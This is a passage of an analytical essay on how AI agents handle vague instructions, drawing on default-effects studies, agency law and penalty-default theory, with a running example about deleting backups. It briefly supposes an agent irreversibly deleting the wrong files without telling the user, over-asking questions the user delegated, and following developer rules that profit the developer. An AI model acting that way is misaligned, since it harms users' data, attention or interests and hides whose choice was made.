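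Effort explains only part of this. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors if they had just moved to a new state. Changing the default answer took a single click, yet 42% chose to donate when the default was non-donor, while 82% stayed donors when the default was donor. Among a third group, who had to choose with no answer filled in, 79% chose to donate. The non-donor default therefore produced far fewer donors than asking people to choose. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults with more than 73,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this kind of research, though it varied widely between studies.

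Now suppose the agent moves the laptop copies to an archive that expires after 90 days, with a 20% chance that it has picked the wrong set. If half of the users whose files were wrongly archived never open the archive, one user in ten loses files they meant to keep when it expires, even though the move was reversible until then.

The percentages from the studies don't apply directly to agents. A person about to lose the only copies of their photographs has a stronger reason to act than someone with a slightly unsuitable pension fund. Some employees may also have taken the company's default as advice and been content with it. But the company had told its employees about the plan, whereas an agent's user may have missed a sentence about an archive near the end of a long report.

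Carroll and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied the effect of requiring an answer at a company that made new employees state whether they wanted to join its savings plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. In the researchers' model, requiring a decision is best when people want different things and tend to put decisions off, while a default is better when people know too little to choose well. Requiring a decision therefore suits the backups, where users differ and know which photographs matter to them, but an agent shouldn't ask most people which compression method to use for the archive.

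If the agent has to act before it gets an answer, it can raise the matter again shortly before the step becomes permanent. For example, it can tell the user that the archive expires on Friday and holds the only copies of 31 photographs. This lets the user make the choice, which the first message may not have done.

### Rules that the developer wrote

A rule to take the least drastic option leaves the agent with weak discretion, since deleting a backup set that it could have archived would break the rule. This limits the agent's power over the user's files by giving some of that power to whoever wrote the rule. The lieutenant who tells the sergeant to take his most experienced men has made part of the choice himself. If the developer wrote the rule about backups, the developer has also made part of the choice, and the user may not know that the rule exists.

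OpenAI sets such rules in its *Model Spec*. It says that anyone at the company can propose a change, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. It also collects feedback from the public. This process is fairly open for a software company, but the person whose disk is full still doesn't make the decision.

A developer could reply that the rule only predicts what most users want. If the prediction is good, most users will be glad of it. But even the judgement that archiving is less drastic than deleting depends on what the user values. If the laptop copies include medical records that the user wants destroyed before anyone else can see them, moving them to an online archive is the more drastic step, because it puts another copy on someone else's server.

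A rule can also benefit the developer who writes it. An agent that always moves files to its developer's paid storage would be following a cautious rule and earning the company money. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company, but a rule like this can bring in revenue even if the model has no such goal. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that developers have persistent and extensive influence over what an agent does, even while it purports to act for the user, and that much of this influence is obscured. She calls these developers the agent's "shadow principals". Stocker and Lehr (2025) extend the term to platforms and advertisers in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

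How easily users can take back the choice depends on the kind of rule. In OpenAI's scheme, context is enough to override a guideline, such as a preference for formal language. The rules on side effects require an explicit override from the user, which a 2026 revision made possible. Research on defaults suggests that few users will do this, and they can't do it for a rule they don't know exists.

The user can also choose the rule. When an agent first gets access to someone's files, it could ask whether to archive, delete or ask when it isn't sure. One answer would settle hundreds of later cases. The agent would still have only weak discretion, but the standard would come from the user. But if an agent works on a system that other people share, they also have an interest in its caution, and the user shouldn't be able to waive that for them.

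### Stopping before a deadline

When an agent stops, the choice stays open only while there is still time to make it, as with the fare that expires at midnight. An agent that asks a question with a deadline should therefore state the deadline and what it will do if it gets no answer.

Suppose two conference workshops fit a user's request and registration closes at five. The agent could tell the user that at half past four it will book a refundable place at one of them. It could also book both for an hour or two, although this may keep someone else out. Either way, a user who reads the message at six still has a choice.

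### When the user says "you decide"

People hand over work partly to have fewer decisions to make. This is a serious objection to treating a choice the agent makes as one the user has lost, as the discussion has done so far. A user who says "you decide" has chosen to delegate the decision, and an agent that responds with a list of options has not followed a clear instruction.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that forcing people to choose can itself be paternalistic when they would rather leave the matter to someone else. Whoever insists on an answer has decided for them how they should spend their attention. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites related work by the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who points out that a principal may leave instructions vague on purpose, either because they expect the agent to be better placed to decide when the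 time comes or because they can't list everything that might happen.

Some questions also shift responsibility to the user without giving them any more control. For example, an agent might ask a shop owner which of two database indexes to rebuild. An owner who has no way to compare them will probably pick the first, and if the shop's website then fails, the log will show that the owner approved the rebuild.

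The three tests are compatible with this objection if they apply to the decision to delegate. A user who knows about both sets of backups and says "delete whichever you like" knows there is a choice, sees the options and could pick one. That user has given the agent strong discretion, so a further question would be over-asking. But a user who says "just deal with the old backups" while thinking there is only one set hasn't delegated the choice between two.

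### Telling delegation from an oversight

An agent usually can't tell which of these users it is working for. The best evidence is whether the user has mentioned the alternatives or recently seen them, for example by opening the folder that holds both sets. It also matters who is better placed to judge. Users often leave technical details to the agent because they don't know about them, but they seldom want it to judge which photographs matter. An earlier reply of "whichever is easier" to a similar question is also some evidence, if the stakes were similar.

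How strong this evidence needs to be depends on what a mistake would do. Let d be the probability that the user meant to leave the choice to the agent. If they did, suppose that either set will do and deleting one is worth 10. If they didn't, deleting the laptop copies at 80% confidence is worth −32, as before. Deleting without asking is then worth

10d − 32(1 − d) = 42d − 32

Asking is worth 8, so the agent should ask unless d is above 40/42, or about 0.95. A person who has just said "you decide" may find a question more irritating than usual. If this raises the penalty for asking from 2 to 4, the threshold falls to 38/42, or about 0.90. With the date format, the agent should guess regardless of the value of d, because guessing is worth at least 8.6.

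Delegation can also lapse. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that it should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the user says "delete whichever set you like", and the agent then finds that the snapshots contain the only copy of some tax records. The user probably believed that both sets were disposable, so the choice they delegated differs from the one the agent now faces, and the agent should tell them what it found.

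If the agent can't tell whether the user meant to delegate, it could ask, "There are two sets. Would you like to pick, or shall I?" For a single decision, this is no better than asking which set to delete, since the user has to answer a question either way. Asking who should choose makes more sense at the start of a long job with many similar choices. OpenAI suggests recording the agreed scope of autonomy in a form with a space for additional details. The kinds of choice the user has handed over could be listed there, so that the agent doesn't have to infer them from a casual remark.

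### How the law treats unclear instructions

Lawyers have long dealt with vague instructions to human agents. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct specify or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by an expression, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to the principal.

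This rule fills many gaps. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol with the principal's money but not a games console. The rule also settles some versions of the backup request. If the user has always called the laptop copies "the old backups", the agent knows what they mean, even if a stranger would think of the snapshots. If there is no such history, a reasonable person who had seen both folders would conclude that the instruction fits either, so the rule doesn't tell the agent which set to delete.

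In another of the casebook's examples, a routine step contains a hidden decision. A photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that her authority goes no further. One cheque from a magazine has a line on the back saying that endorsement releases all claims against the magazine. If she deposited it as usual, she would purport to give up the photographer's legal rights, which is beyond her authority as she understands it. An AI agent is in much the same position when it has permission to download a program but the installer requires it to accept new terms on the user's behalf.

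Section 2.02 doesn't mention asking. According to Kolt, an agent can sometimes be obliged to seek clarification, though asking burdens the principal and can undermine the point of delegating. The agent has a separate duty to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows the principal would want. The existence of a second set of backups is surely such a fact. This duty applies whether or not the agent had authority to delete, so it is a reason to tell the user about the other set even when the agent's reading of the instruction was reasonable.

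If an agent reads an ambiguous instruction reasonably but gets it wrong, the principal usually bears the loss. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) held that the principal can't shift such a loss to the agent. This gives principals a reason to write clear instructions, but it is little help to a user who doesn't know that their instruction is unclear.

### Rules that make someone speak up

Courts often fill a gap in a contract with the term that the parties would probably have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued that courts should sometimes use a "penalty default" instead, a term that at least one party dislikes, to give that party a reason to raise the matter beforehand. For example, a court can supply a reasonable price if an American contract for the sale of goods omits one, but it won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. This rule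 gives the buyer and seller a reason to state the quantity, which they can do much more easily than a judge can work it out later.

The penalty should fall on the party with the information. In the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*, a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering the mill's broken crankshaft to the makers of a replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. This rule gives a mill owner who could lose an unusual amount a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

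With the backups, the user knows which files they want to keep, and the agent has found that there are two sets. The agent has to speak first, because the user can't answer a question they don't know exists. That suggests the penalty should fall on the agent. A harness could refuse to run a deletion whenever more than one folder fits the instruction and the user hasn't said which they mean, much as a court refuses to enforce a contract without a quantity. If developers trained an agent under this rule and rewarded it for finished tasks, it would earn nothing by guessing and the full reward by asking. The harness would still have to detect that two folders fit, which is difficult, and the rule would be a nuisance if it also covered date formats.

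Einer Elhauge's *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002) proposes something similar for unclear laws. Elhauge argues that judges should normally follow their best estimate of what the legislature wants. When they can't estimate it with any confidence, they should consider choosing the reading that the legislature is most likely to correct if it is wrong. He says this explains why courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors can persuade the legislature to change the law if that reading is too lenient, but defendants have much less chance of getting the legislature's attention if a reading is too harsh.

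An agent that can't ask could likewise choose the step whose failure the user will notice. If it leaves both sets of backups in place, the computer will soon warn the user that the disk is full, whereas they may not find out for a year that it deleted the wrong set. The same reasoning favours writing "currency not given" in a report over guessing that the amounts are in euros, because the user is more likely to notice a blank than a plausible guess. This reason for restraint is separate from reversibility, since a change can be easy to undo but almost impossible to notice. The limits that Elhauge sets for judges apply here too. The user has to be likely to make the correction, and until they do, they must put up with a full disk or an incomplete report.

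### Where the comparison with human agents fails

Several legal scholars have drawn on agency law in this way. The comparison holds best for the problem that human and AI agents share: nobody can write complete instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law recognises implied authority because agents often have to act without full instructions. Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents without claiming that it governs them. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can't "at present" be an agent in the legal sense, and scholars disagree about whether this should change.

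The law also relies on standards that are hard to apply to software. One is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood, but Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents, unlike lawyers and brokers, have no established professional standard to be compared with. Another is what the agent knew or should have known, and Kolt considers it unclear how to determine this for an AI agent. If an agent deletes the snapshots without mentioning the laptop copies, its logs may show that it listed both folders, but not whether it considered the laptop copies.

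Legal penalties cannot work on an AI agent as they do on a person because, as Cheong and colleagues observe, it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A penalty default would have to act on the developer, who can be sued and can change the product, or on the model through its training. It may still be hard to prove which of the companies behind an agent caused a mistake.

The hardest problem is that the law depends on knowing who the principal is. When a client hires a broker, for example, the broker owes that client loyalty. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another run it, and a third write the harness, and each affects what the agent does with the user's request. Cheong and colleagues conclude that the identity of the principal is indeterminate. This seems too strong for the backups, which plainly belong to the user, but it fits cases where a developer's rule determines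 whether the agent archives or deletes them.

Human agents sometimes serve two principals as well, and developers could borrow the legal rule for such cases. Under the American Law Institute's section 8.06, an agent acting for both sides of a transaction must tell each side that it also acts for the other, and disclose any facts that would affect their judgement. An AI agent could similarly tell the user that it archived the files because its developer's rules favour archiving, and explain how to change that setting. The user would then know that the developer had made the choice in advance.
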